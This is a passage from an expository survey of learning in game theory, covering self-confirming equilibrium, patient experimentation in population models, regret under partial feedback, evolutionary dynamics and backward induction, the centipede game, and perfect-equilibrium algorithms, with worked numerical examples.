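With three players, the first step can fail because two of them may hold different beliefs about the third. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses an example devised by Fudenberg and Kreps. Player 1 gives the move either to player 3 or to player 2, who can end the game or give the move to player 3. Player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which player gave them the move. The payoffs below are illustrative numbers that fit the beliefs the paper describes.

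| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 passes, player 2 stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 3 gets the game and chooses left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 3 gets the game and chooses right | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that player 3 would choose left. If player 2 will stop, player 1 is willing to pass only if 3p ≤ 1. Player 2 is willing to stop only if 3(1 − p) ≤ 1. Adding the two conditions gives 3 ≤ 2, so no value of p satisfies both. Safe play, in which player 1 passes and player 2 stops, is therefore never a Nash equilibrium. Player 3 moves in every Nash equilibrium of the game, and players 1 and 2 earn a total of 3 instead of 2.

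Now suppose that player 1 believes p is 25% and player 2 believes it is 75%. Each expects to earn 0.75 by handing the game to player 3, so each prefers the safe payoff of 1. Player 3 therefore never moves, and players 1 and 2 never see evidence against their beliefs, even though they cannot both be right.

The example depends on player 3 not knowing who handed over the game. If player 3 could tell, the strategy "right after player 1, left after player 2" would punish whoever did it. Both players would then be correct to expect a bad result, and safe play would be a Nash equilibrium. A game has observed deviators if the other players can always identify who left the expected path. In such games, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to a Nash outcome if each player has a single belief and thinks the opponents randomise independently. The 1993 paper had claimed this for a wider class of equilibria.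 *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to the wider claim, but the result for observed deviators still holds.

The condition on independence is also necessary, because a player can be mistaken without disagreeing with anyone. Suppose Ann can stop and earn 1, or bet on the coins Bob and Carol will show. A winning bet on two heads or on two tails pays 1.8, and a winning bet that the coins differ pays 3. Ann thinks Bob and Carol always show the same side, heads or tails with equal probability. She values the three bets at 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so she stops and never sees the coins. But if Bob and Carol choose independently, at least one of the bets earns more than 1 on average, whatever their probabilities of showing heads. Either their coins differ more than a third of the time, or they match so often that both show one particular side at least 62%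 of the time.

The condition that each player has a single belief can fail when many people take turns in the same role, even in a game with only two roles. In the entry game, suppose half of the entrants expect a price war and stay out, while the other half enter and find that the incumbent accommodates. Those who stay out never learn that they are wrong. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because an incumbent that faces entry accommodates, so every entrant should enter. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review notes that departures from Nash equilibrium of this type seem to occur in laboratory experiments.

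Knowing the other players' payoffs removes some of these mistakes. Dekel and colleagues vary what player 3 earns in the three-player game. If player 3 prefers the same move whoever handed over the game, and players 1 and 2 know this and reason from it, they both forecast that move, and one of them hands the game over. If player 3's best move depends on who handed over the game, safe play can survive, because player 1 may expect player 3 to believe that one of them did it while player 2 expects player 3 to believe it was the other.

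### What an experiment is worth

Players could also find out by trying the risky move. Suppose player 1 in the three-player game is unsure about p and has beliefs with density 3(1 − p)², whose average is 25%. Handing over the game once earns 0.75 on average instead of 1, so player 1 expects to lose 0.25 by experimenting. With probability 1/4, player 3 chooses left, which raises player 1's estimate of p to 40% and makes handing over the game worth 1.2 a round. If player 3 chooses right, player 1 can go back to passing. The experiment therefore adds, on average, at least 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05 to player 1's payoff in every later round.

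Whether this is worthwhile depends on player 1's patience. If player 1 values each round at β times the one before, later gains add up to at least 0.05 · β/(1 − β), which exceeds 0.25 when β is above 5/6. An impatient player 1 would pass forever. A patient player 1 who was certain that p is 25% would also pass forever, because an experiment could not change that belief.

In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) give an example in which a large number of commuters choose between two routes. Route B always takes, say, half an hour, and route A takes either no time or an hour. The probability that A takes an hour equals the share of commuters who use it. Newcomers believe that this probability averages 75%, and they see only what happens on the route they take.

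If β is below 1/3, everyone takes route B forever, although route A is empty and would take no time. If β³ is above 70/71, which means β is above about 0.995, every newcomer tries A first. As β approaches 1, the share of commuters on A approaches 1/2, which is the equilibrium for informed commuters. Patience corrects the mistake but saves nobody any time, because the average trip takes half an hour whether all commuters use B or they are evenly divided. The best division would put a quarter of them on A and cut the average trip to about 26 minutes.

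### Steady states in a large population

To find out how much people would experiment, Fudenberg and Levine introduced a population model in a second paper of 1993. Fudenberg and He use the following version:

1. Each role in the game has a large population of agents. In every period, each agent meets randomly chosen opponents and plays the game once.
2. After the match, the agent sees the path that play took and nothing else. Agents learn only from their own matches.
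3. An agent survives to the next period with probability γ and values future payoffs at a rate of δ per period, so the effective discount factor is β = δγ. Newborn agents, who have no experience, replace those who leave.
4. Each agent chooses plans that maximise expected lifetime payoff, given their beliefs. This includes experimenting whenever that is worth the cost.

With δ and γ both at 0.99, β is about 0.98, so an agent plans for roughly 50 matches. Agents are matched at random in a large population, so they have no reason to influence an opponent they are unlikely to meet again. They believe the opposing populations play the same way in every period. In a steady state they are right, because the mix of experience in each population stays constant even though individual agents learn and leave.

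Impatient agents can get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium, as in the examples above. The theorems concern the limit in which agents become very patient and live very long. According to Fudenberg and He, the 1993 paper gave every agent a fixed lifetime and showed that steady states approach Nash equilibrium if lifetimes grow sufficiently faster than patience. Their 2018 paper used random lifetimes and reached the same conclusion when lifetimes go to infinity first and patience increases afterwards.

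The proofs depended on the order of the limits. An agent with a given degree of patience eventually stops finding further information valuable. If lifetimes are long enough, most agents alive at any time have passed that point and simply play what is best. When patience grows as fast as lifetimes or faster, this argument fails, because agents might experiment for much of their lives.

### Nash convergence at any relative rates

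Fudenberg and He removed this restriction in November 2026, using proofs generated by the AI models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They showed that every limit of steady states is a Nash equilibrium as δ and γ both approach 1, at any relative rates. The result covers any finite game tree with perfect recall and any number of players. They proved the same result for fixed lifetimes.

The main obstacle is that the opponents' play an agent is learning about changes with the agents' own patience. Against any fixed opponents, a sufficiently patient agent earns close to the best possible payoff. But more patient agents experiment differently, which changes how their opponents play. As patience increases, play could shift towards cases where learning is especially slow, and do so quickly enough to cancel the gain from patience. Fudenberg and He therefore needed a bound on an agent's losses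 that holds for all possible opponents at once.

Such a bound requires a condition on agents' initial beliefs. An agent's initial density, divided by a benchmark density, must lie between two positive constants, c₋ and c₊. The benchmark is the product of independent Dirichlet distributions, one for each information set of the opponents. Dirichlet distributions are a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and include the density 3(1 − p)² above.

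This allows beliefs about different information sets to be related, but only to a limited degree. For example, for two unknown probabilities p₁ and p₂, the density 1 + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) always lies between 1/2 and 3/2. An agent with these beliefs who learns that p₁ is high raises their estimate of p₂. However much evidence arrives, the agent's density differs from the one the benchmark would produce by a factor of at most c₊/c₋, which is 3 in this example.

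The proof bounds how often an agent makes a mistake that substantially lowers its payoff. Let H = 1/(1 − β) be the number of matches the agent effectively plans ahead.

1. An agent could try every plan about H^(2/3) times and then keep the one with the best average. The trials cost about H^(2/3) in total, and so do the remaining errors. The optimal policy does at least as well on average under the agent's own beliefs.
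2. An average under the agent's beliefs says little about what happens if the truth is something the agent thinks unlikely. The condition on beliefs ensures that, with high probability, the agent always gives at least a fixed weight to possibilities close to the truth.
3. Divide the agent's life into stretches of at most H matches. End a stretch early if the agent has seen any particular move about as often during the stretch as in all the time before it.
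4. Within a stretch, compare the true probabilities of what the agent sees with the probabilities the agent expected. They nearly agree for information sets that the agent has seen often. For the others, the early ending keeps the ratio below the order of H^(1/6).
5. The true number of costly mistakes in a stretch is therefore at most of order H^(2/3) · H^(1/6) = H^(5/6). As a share of H matches, this goes to zero.

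In a steady state, a population contains agents of different ages in the same proportions in which one agent expects to live through those ages, so the average loss across the population equals the average loss over a life. If this loss goes to zero in every role, each population's overall play is close to a best response to the others, which is by definition an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The theorem does not establish how patient real people would have to be. Besides the mistakes in step 5, the bound includes the probability that an agent's early observations are badly unrepresentative. In the three-player game with left and right, where players 1 and 2 each learn about two opponents with two moves each, this term shrinks roughly as H^(−1/48), so halving it requires H to grow by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Fudenberg and He say that their bounds do not give a sharp rate, but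 that results giving one seem possible.

The theorem is also consistent with the proofs that learning cannot always lead to a Nash equilibrium. It describes steady states, which exist by a fixed-point argument, but does not show that a population starting elsewhere would ever reach one.

### Beliefs that discourage experiments

Fudenberg and He show that patience does not guarantee enough experimentation, even when agents start with beliefs that rule nothing out. Their first example is a single agent who chooses between two options. Option A pays 1/2 every time, and option B would pay 1 every time. The agent initially gives a probability of 90% to the hypothesis that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0, and spreads the other 10% over all possibilities. If A ever paid anything other than 1/2, the agent would know that the pessimistic hypothesis was false and that B was worth trying. The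 agent therefore prefers to wait for that to happen rather than try B now. Since A always pays 1/2, the agent never tries B, however patient they are.

Their second example is a three-player game in which two players wait for each other.

1. Player 1 chooses Safe or Risky.
2. Player 3 chooses Left or Right without seeing player 1's choice. This has no effect on payoffs, but everyone sees it after the match.
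3. After Safe, player 2 chooses Stop or Pass without knowing whether player 3 went Left or Right. If player 2 stops, players 1 and 2 earn 2/5 each and player 3 earns 0.
4. After Risky or Pass, player 3 chooses a number y, either 0 or 1, without knowing which of the two led there. After Risky, player 1 earns y and player 2 earns 2/5. After Pass, player 2 earns 1 − y and player 1 earns 2/5. Player 3 earns 1 in both cases.

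The argument from the earlier game applies again. If y is 1 with probability P, player 1 is willing to play Safe only if P ≤ 2/5, and player 2 is willing to stop only if 1 − P ≤ 2/5. These conditions cannot both hold, so no Nash equilibrium ever ends with Stop.

Yet for suitable initial beliefs, there is a steady state in which every match goes Safe, Left, Stop, whatever the agents' patience and lifetimes. Player 3 would choose y by tossing a fair coin, so players 1 and 2 each forgo 1/10 per match. Player 1 starts out expecting y to be 1 only 17.5% of the time, and player 2, who prefers the other value, expects that value equally rarely. Each also believes that the more often player 3 goes Left, the more likely y is to be unfavourable to them.

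Every match then makes both players more pessimistic about a choice they have never seen. After ten matches, player 1 expects only 0.085 from Risky. Player 1 now thinks there is a 2.5% chance, down from 15%, that y is 1 more than 40% of the time after Left. That chance would have stayed at 15% if the beliefs about player 3's choices had been independent.

Each player can also wait and learn from the other's risk. If player 2 passes, player 1 sees y and still earns 2/5. After n matches without a Pass, player 1 expects to wait another n + 2 matches for one. But the chance that Risky is any good has shrunk in proportion to 1/(n + 2), so the expected loss from the delay doesn't grow. In the units of Fudenberg and He's proof, waiting loses at most 0.09 through delay and avoids a loss of at least 0.25. Player 1 therefore always prefers to wait, and so does player 2 by a similar calculation.

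These beliefs have a smooth density that is positive everywhere except at the edges, and each player treats the two opponents as independent. They violate the theorem's condition because the density of a favourable y falls to zero as Left becomes nearly certain, so no constant c₋ can bound it from below. The example also refutes an assertion in a 2022 paper by Fudenberg, He and Daniel Clark, although the assertion is correct for beliefs that satisfy the new condition.

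The theorem covers only beliefs that treat every information set as independent and whose densities do not vanish too fast near probabilities of 0 and 1. It is still unknown whether convergence holds for all independent beliefs that rule nothing out. Fudenberg and He also leave open how the relative speeds at which patience and lifetime increase affect which Nash equilibria remain as limits.

### Regret with and without full feedback

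Most regret bounds for game trees assume complete feedback, even about parts of the tree that nobody reached. CFR gets this feedback when one program runs every player, because the program has access to all the strategies.

With this information, safe play in the game with left and right cannot last. Suppose that players 1 and 2 play safe for T rounds, and that player 3 would have chosen left with probability pₜ in round t. Player 1 would have gained a total of Σ(3pₜ − 1) by handing over the game every round, and player 2 would have gained Σ(3(1 − pₜ) − 1). These totals add up to T, so at least one player has regret of at least T/2. A rule with vanishing regret would have moved that player away from safe play. Safe play by both is therefore not even a CCE, although it is self-confirming. Players who see only the path have just as much regret, but they cannot detect it.

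Players who see only their own matches can still have vanishing regret if their learning rule makes them explore, as in the results on sampled play for the EFCE. Such a rule gives every action some probability, whatever the player believes about it, and its regret bound includes the payoff lost by exploring. In the population model, agents decide whether exploring is worthwhile. If they decide against it, play may settle at a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, a possibility that Sahitaj and colleagues trace to work from the 1990s.

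The two theories also lead to different equilibria, partly because players are matched differently. In the regret model, the same players face each other in every round, so their choices can become correlated, and low regret does not in general lead to a Nash equilibrium. In the population model, each agent meets strangers drawn independently from the other populations, which prevents this correlation. Populations that play best responses are therefore responding to independent strategies, so the result is a Nash equilibrium even with three or more players.

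## Why learning can preserve threats that are not credible

Mistaken beliefs can persist when no player accepts a lower payoff to test them. A threat that is not credible can persist even when players know what every strategy would earn. While no entrant appears, an incumbent earns the same whether or not it plans a price war. Learning rules respond to differences in payoff, so they don't push the incumbent to abandon the plan.

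Backward induction removes such threats by working back from the end of the tree. After entry, the incumbent earns 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can then expect 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single decision point, contains everything that follows and does not split any information set. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. "Stay out, fight" is not subgame perfect because an incumbent facing entry would earn 2 more by accommodating. In finite games of perfect information, where players see all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria, and for almost all payoffs there is only one.

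### The entry game under replicator dynamics

The replicator dynamics are the standard model of evolutionary game theory. Entrants from one large population meet incumbents from another at random, and the share of each strategy in a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Two players who use Hedge with a very small learning rate follow the same paths.

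Let x be the share of entrants who enter and y the share of incumbents who would fight. Entering earns 1 − 2y on average, and fighting earns 2x less than accommodating, so

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and y′ = −2xy(1 − y).

The share of incumbents who would fight, y, never rises, but it falls more slowly as the share of entrants who enter, x, shrinks. Along any path, y(1 − y)/(1 − x)² stays constant, and this determines where play ends up. From x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, the constant is 1/9, so entry dies out while about 87% of incumbents still threaten to fight. From y = 0.9 and any x above 0.4, y falls below one half before entry dies out, and play reaches entry and accommodation. The threat survives from 1/2 − π/8, or about 11%, of all possible starting points.

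### Equilibria in connected sets

With no entry, every y from 1/2 to 1 is a Nash equilibrium, so the threat equilibria form a line segment. Theorists call such a connected set a component. The usual test of an equilibrium is asymptotic stability, which means that play that starts nearby stays nearby and returns to it. No single point on the segment passes, because play that starts at a neighbouring equilibrium stays there.

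The test does separate the two outcomes when applied to whole components. The segment fails at its lower end. From x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, fighting becomes rarer until entry earns more than staying out, and play then leaves the segment for good. Entry with accommodation passes. In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Extensive Form Games*, a 2004 review of Ross Cressman's book on the subject, Sandholm notes that some paths in this type of game end at the threat, but only the subgame-perfect component is asymptotically stable.

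One part of this holds for any number of players. *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games* (Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels, 2002) combines a description of the components with an earlier test that assigns each component a whole number, its index. In perfect-information games with almost any payoffs, a component can be asymptotically stable under a broad class of evolutionary dynamics only if its index is 1. The component that contains the subgame-perfect equilibrium has index 1, and all others have index 0. Components that rest on threats that are not credible therefore cannot be asymptotically stable under these dynamics, though the component that contains the subgame-perfect equilibrium may also fail to be.

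The entry game illustrates what index 0 means. Suppose the incumbent earned 2.01 instead of 2 by planning to accommodate when nobody enters, a change that is possible in the payoff table but not in the game tree. Fighting would then be strictly worse than accommodating, and the segment of equilibria that rely on the threat to fight would disappear. The equilibrium with entry and accommodation would remain after this or any other tiny change in the payoffs.

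The shape of the components does depend on the number of players. With two players, the average of two equilibria in the same component is again an equilibrium. A three-player example from Demichelis and colleagues breaks this rule:

| Course of play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 passes, player 2 stops | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both pass, player 3 goes left | 9 | 1 | 2 |
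| Both pass, player 3 goes right | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Player 1 stops in both of the following equilibria. In one, player 2 would always pass and player 3 would go left half the time, so passing would be worth 5 to player 1. In the other, player 2 would stop four times in nine and player 3 would always go left, which again makes passing worth 5. If we average the two equilibria, player 2 stops two times in nine and player 3 goes left three times in four. Passing is then worth 7/9 × 7, or about 5.4, so player 1 should no longer stop. Averaging the opponents' strategies separately has the same effect here as in the traffic light game, even though neither opponent moves in either equilibrium.

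### Longer trees

Schlag and Cressman proved in *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction* that in almost all perfect-information games, replicator dynamics lead to a Nash equilibrium if every strategy is present at the start. At most one component is stable, and play in it follows the backward-induction path. A stable component is guaranteed to exist only if the tree has at most three consecutive decisions. In one longer game, some trajectories that start close to the backward-induction component move away and never return. In a later version, Cressman and Schlag also considered rare mutations and concluded that the process fully justifies backward induction only with two players, two actions at each decision point and at most three consecutive decisions.

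The centipede game is the standard example of a long game tree. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop, which ends the game, or continue, which lowers the mover's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. With eight decision points, each player earns 8 if nobody ever stops. But the last mover earns 1 more by stopping, so the player before should stop one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. Under backward induction, the first player therefore stops immediately and both players earn 0. The same happens in every Nash equilibrium.

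Sandholm reports that replicator dynamics in the centipede game always end in a Nash equilibrium if every strategy is present at the start. The component of Nash equilibria is asymptotically stable with two or three decision points, but with more, some paths that start close to it first move far away.

For example, in the game with four decision points, suppose all first movers stop at once, while a fifth of second movers plan to continue throughout and the rest plan to stop immediately. A first mover who always continued would win 4 against those who continue and lose 1 against those who stop, and so would break even on average. If slightly more than a fifth plan to continue, first movers who always continue become more common. A second mover who meets one earns 3 by stopping at the first chance, 5 by stopping at the last and 4 by never stopping, so continuing spreads among second movers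 too. For a while, continuing in each population encourages it in the other, but cooperation eventually unravels.

Replicator dynamics over whole plans can also make a stable equilibrium unstable when a tree has separate branches. Sandholm describes an example of Cressman's in which two players see a coin toss and then play a version of rock-paper-scissors whose only equilibrium is stable when the game is played without the toss. With the toss, the equilibrium component becomes unstable. If agents who play rock after heads also tend to play paper after tails, rock's success after heads spreads paper after tails, whether or not paper does well there.

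This problem disappears if choices on different branches start out statistically independent, because replicator dynamics preserve this independence. The set of such states is called the Wright manifold. A Hedge learner that starts with equal weights on all plans always stays in this set, because the weight of each plan is a product of factors, one for each of its actions.

The threat also persists under learning in the more compact sequence form. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) gives replicator dynamics for this form that produce the same play as the dynamics over plans, with exponentially less computation.

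### Rare mistakes

Small mistakes can break the tie by leading some agents to decisions that play would otherwise not reach. Suppose that, per unit of time, newcomers who choose at random replace a small share μ of agents in each population of the entry game. While most incumbents would fight, the share of entrants who enter settles near μ/(4y − 2). The share of incumbents who would fight, y, then falls, both because newcomers choose at random and because fighting those who do enter lowers an incumbent's payoff. From y = 0.87, y falls to one half after about 0.44/μ units of time, or about 440 units when μ = 0.001, and entry takes over.

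Different mistakes can preserve the threat. If newcomers are ten times as common among incumbents as among entrants, and 90% of the new incumbents would fight, play can settle where about 89% of incumbents would fight and almost nobody enters. The pressure against fighting is proportional to the amount of entry, which is of order μ. The flow of newcomers is also of order μ, so either can be stronger.

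Learning rules that respond only to which action is better, however small the difference, behave differently. Under best-response dynamics, agents switch to the currently best strategy at a constant rate. If 10% of entrants enter and 90% of incumbents would fight at the start (x = 0.1, y = 0.9), both shares shrink by the same proportion until 5.6% of entrants enter and 50% of incumbents would fight. Entry then becomes the better choice and takes over, as it does from any starting point with some entry.

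Sandholm and two co-authors report a 2016 result by Xu that best-response dynamics converge to a component of Nash equilibria in almost all perfect-information games, but this component need not be the subgame-perfect one. Approximate best responses lead to backward induction if no player moves twice along any path through the tree and every strategy is in use at the start.

*Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) proves the strongest result in favour of backward induction. The result holds for any number of players and any length of tree, provided the game has perfect information and a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each decision point has its own population of m agents. In every period, one agent per population may change its action, either through selection, which replaces the action with a strictly better one if one exists, or through a rare mutation, which picks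 an action at random. As mutations become rarer and populations larger, almost all agents use their backward-induction action almost all the time, even at decision points that play rarely reaches.

Populations have to be large because small ones can keep a threat that is not credible. In one of Hart's three-player games, player 1 stops and earns 4 or passes to player 2. If player 2 stops, player 1 earns 5 and player 2 earns 9. If player 2 passes, player 1 earns 0, and player 3 chooses whether player 2 earns 10 or 0. Player 3 prefers to choose 10, so player 2 should pass and player 1 should stop. But if more than a tenth of the agents in player 3's role would choose 0, player 2 does better to stop. Player 3 then never moves, and random drift alone seldom brings that share below a tenth.

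In a large population, a single mutant in player 2's role who passes keeps doing so for a long time, because selection considers only one of the m agents per period. Meanwhile, player 3 gets to move, and selection works at full strength in player 3's population. While such mutants are rare, selection changes actions in that population roughly m/2 times as often as mutation does, or about 50 times as often with 100 agents per population.

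In Hart's argument, play can reach a decision point several mistakes off the path without several mutations happening at once. A mutant at a point that play doesn't reach earns the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't act on it until another mutation leads play there. Reaching a point two mistakes away therefore takes on the order of 4/μ periods, instead of the 4/μ² it would take if both mutations had to coincide.

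Hart's proof requires the expected number of mutations per generation to stay above some positive level, but *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* showed that the result holds without this condition. Hart also assumes a separate population at each decision point, which is harder to give up. Xu (2013), in *Evolutionary Stability in General Extensive-Form Games of Perfect Information*, found that if one player can move more than once along a path, states outside the backward-induction component can remain stable even as populations grow without limit.

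An earlier model, in *An evolutionary analysis of backward and forward induction* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1993), gives a weaker result. Its agents have actions and conjectures about play at every decision point, and both can change. In a class of perfect-information games, the states that survive rare mutations always include the subgame-perfect outcome, but they exclude all other outcomes only under stringent conditions. Hart objects that genes could hardly encode conjectures about other populations, but this objection is weaker if the agents are people who learn.

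Hart finds it striking that mechanical selection and full rationality both lead to backward induction, while Cressman and Schlag conclude that evolution supports it only in simple games. Much of this disagreement comes from how strongly agents respond to tiny payoff differences. Hart's selection acts on any advantage, however small, with the same probability, so one mutant entrant is enough to move every incumbent away from fighting. Under replicator dynamics, one entrant among a million has almost no effect. Imitation alone does not explain the difference, because Hart's theorem still holds when agents adopt better actions in proportion to how common those actions already are. Hart left dynamics that depend on the size of payoff differences for later work, and noted that large populations might then weaken selection.

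### Judging strategies by a few trials

People in experiments often keep the centipede game going until close to the end. *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) explains this without assuming that players are irrational or care about each other. In the model, an agent who reconsiders their strategy tries each one κ times, each time against a newly drawn opponent, and adopts the one with the highest total payoff.

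With one trial per strategy and at least three decision points, play moves away from the backward-induction state after any disturbance. Suppose that, in the game with four decision points, nearly everyone stops at once, but in each population a small share ε plans to continue once and another share ε plans always to continue. A second mover who tests "always continue" meets one of these cooperative opponents with probability 2ε. That trial usually earns more than the trials of the other strategies, because in those the opponent most likely stopped at once. About 2ε of the second movers who reconsider therefore adopt "always continue", while only ε of them give it up. The strategy spreads even though stopping at the last decision point is never worse and sometimes better.

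For games with three to six decision points, Sandholm and colleagues proved that exactly one other rest point exists and that it is stable. At that rest point, only 11% of first movers stop immediately in the game with four decision points. Numerical calculations gave the same result for games with up to 20 decision points. In games of any length, at least 96% of matches at such a rest point reach one of the last five possible endings. Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán (2022), in *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation*, found high cooperation in the centipede game when agents compare only two strategies.

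More trials do not quickly restore backward induction. In a game with an even number of decision points, the backward-induction state is unstable until κ exceeds that number. Even once it is stable, it attracts less than 0.01% of all starting points in a game with four decision points and up to 100 trials. At 200 trials, play cycles, and between 16% and 45% of first movers continue at the first decision. These results do not contradict Hart, because the agents here have noisy evidence, while Hart's always recognise a better action. They do count against backward induction as a prediction of how people play long games after limited experience.

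### Algorithms that force mistakes

A programmer can require every player to make mistakes. This is useful in poker, which has hardly any subgames because hidden cards tie different branches together in information sets. Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium applies to such games. Players must take each action with at least a small probability ε, and the perfect equilibria are the limits of the Nash equilibria under that restriction as ε goes to zero. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own. According to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025), an equilibrium of either kind is not always an equilibrium of the other.

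Ordinary regret rules need little change. With n actions at an information set, the rule chooses a distribution x̂ as usual, and the player uses

x = (1 − nε) · x̂ + ε

for each action. In the entry game, let ε be 1%. The entrant then enters at least 1% of the time, so an incumbent who fights more than it must loses at least 0.02 per round for each unit of excess probability. If the incumbent uses Hedge, its regret bound guarantees that the average excess is below 10% after about 780,000 rounds, whatever the entrant does. Without forced entry, the incumbent could threaten to fight forever with no regret.

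Deep in a tree the pressure is much weaker. If play reaches a decision only after three forced mistakes, it does so with probability ε³, or one in a million in this example. A larger ε speeds up learning but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this trade-off by adjusting the forced probabilities during learning, according to how close play is to equilibrium at each information set. Its method, RTCFR, combines CFR with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. The current strategies are guaranteed to converge to an approximate perfect equilibrium, but only in two-player zero-sum games. In the paper's experiments, RTCFR did better than earlier algorithms at finding both Nash and perfect equilibria.

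Outside two-player zero-sum games, refined equilibria are hard to compute in the same way as Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Hansen and Lund on quasi-proper equilibria, a stricter version of quasi-perfect equilibria in which players make worse mistakes much less often. Finding one is PPAD-complete with two players, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players it is FIXPₐ-complete, as is finding a point close to an exact Nash equilibrium.
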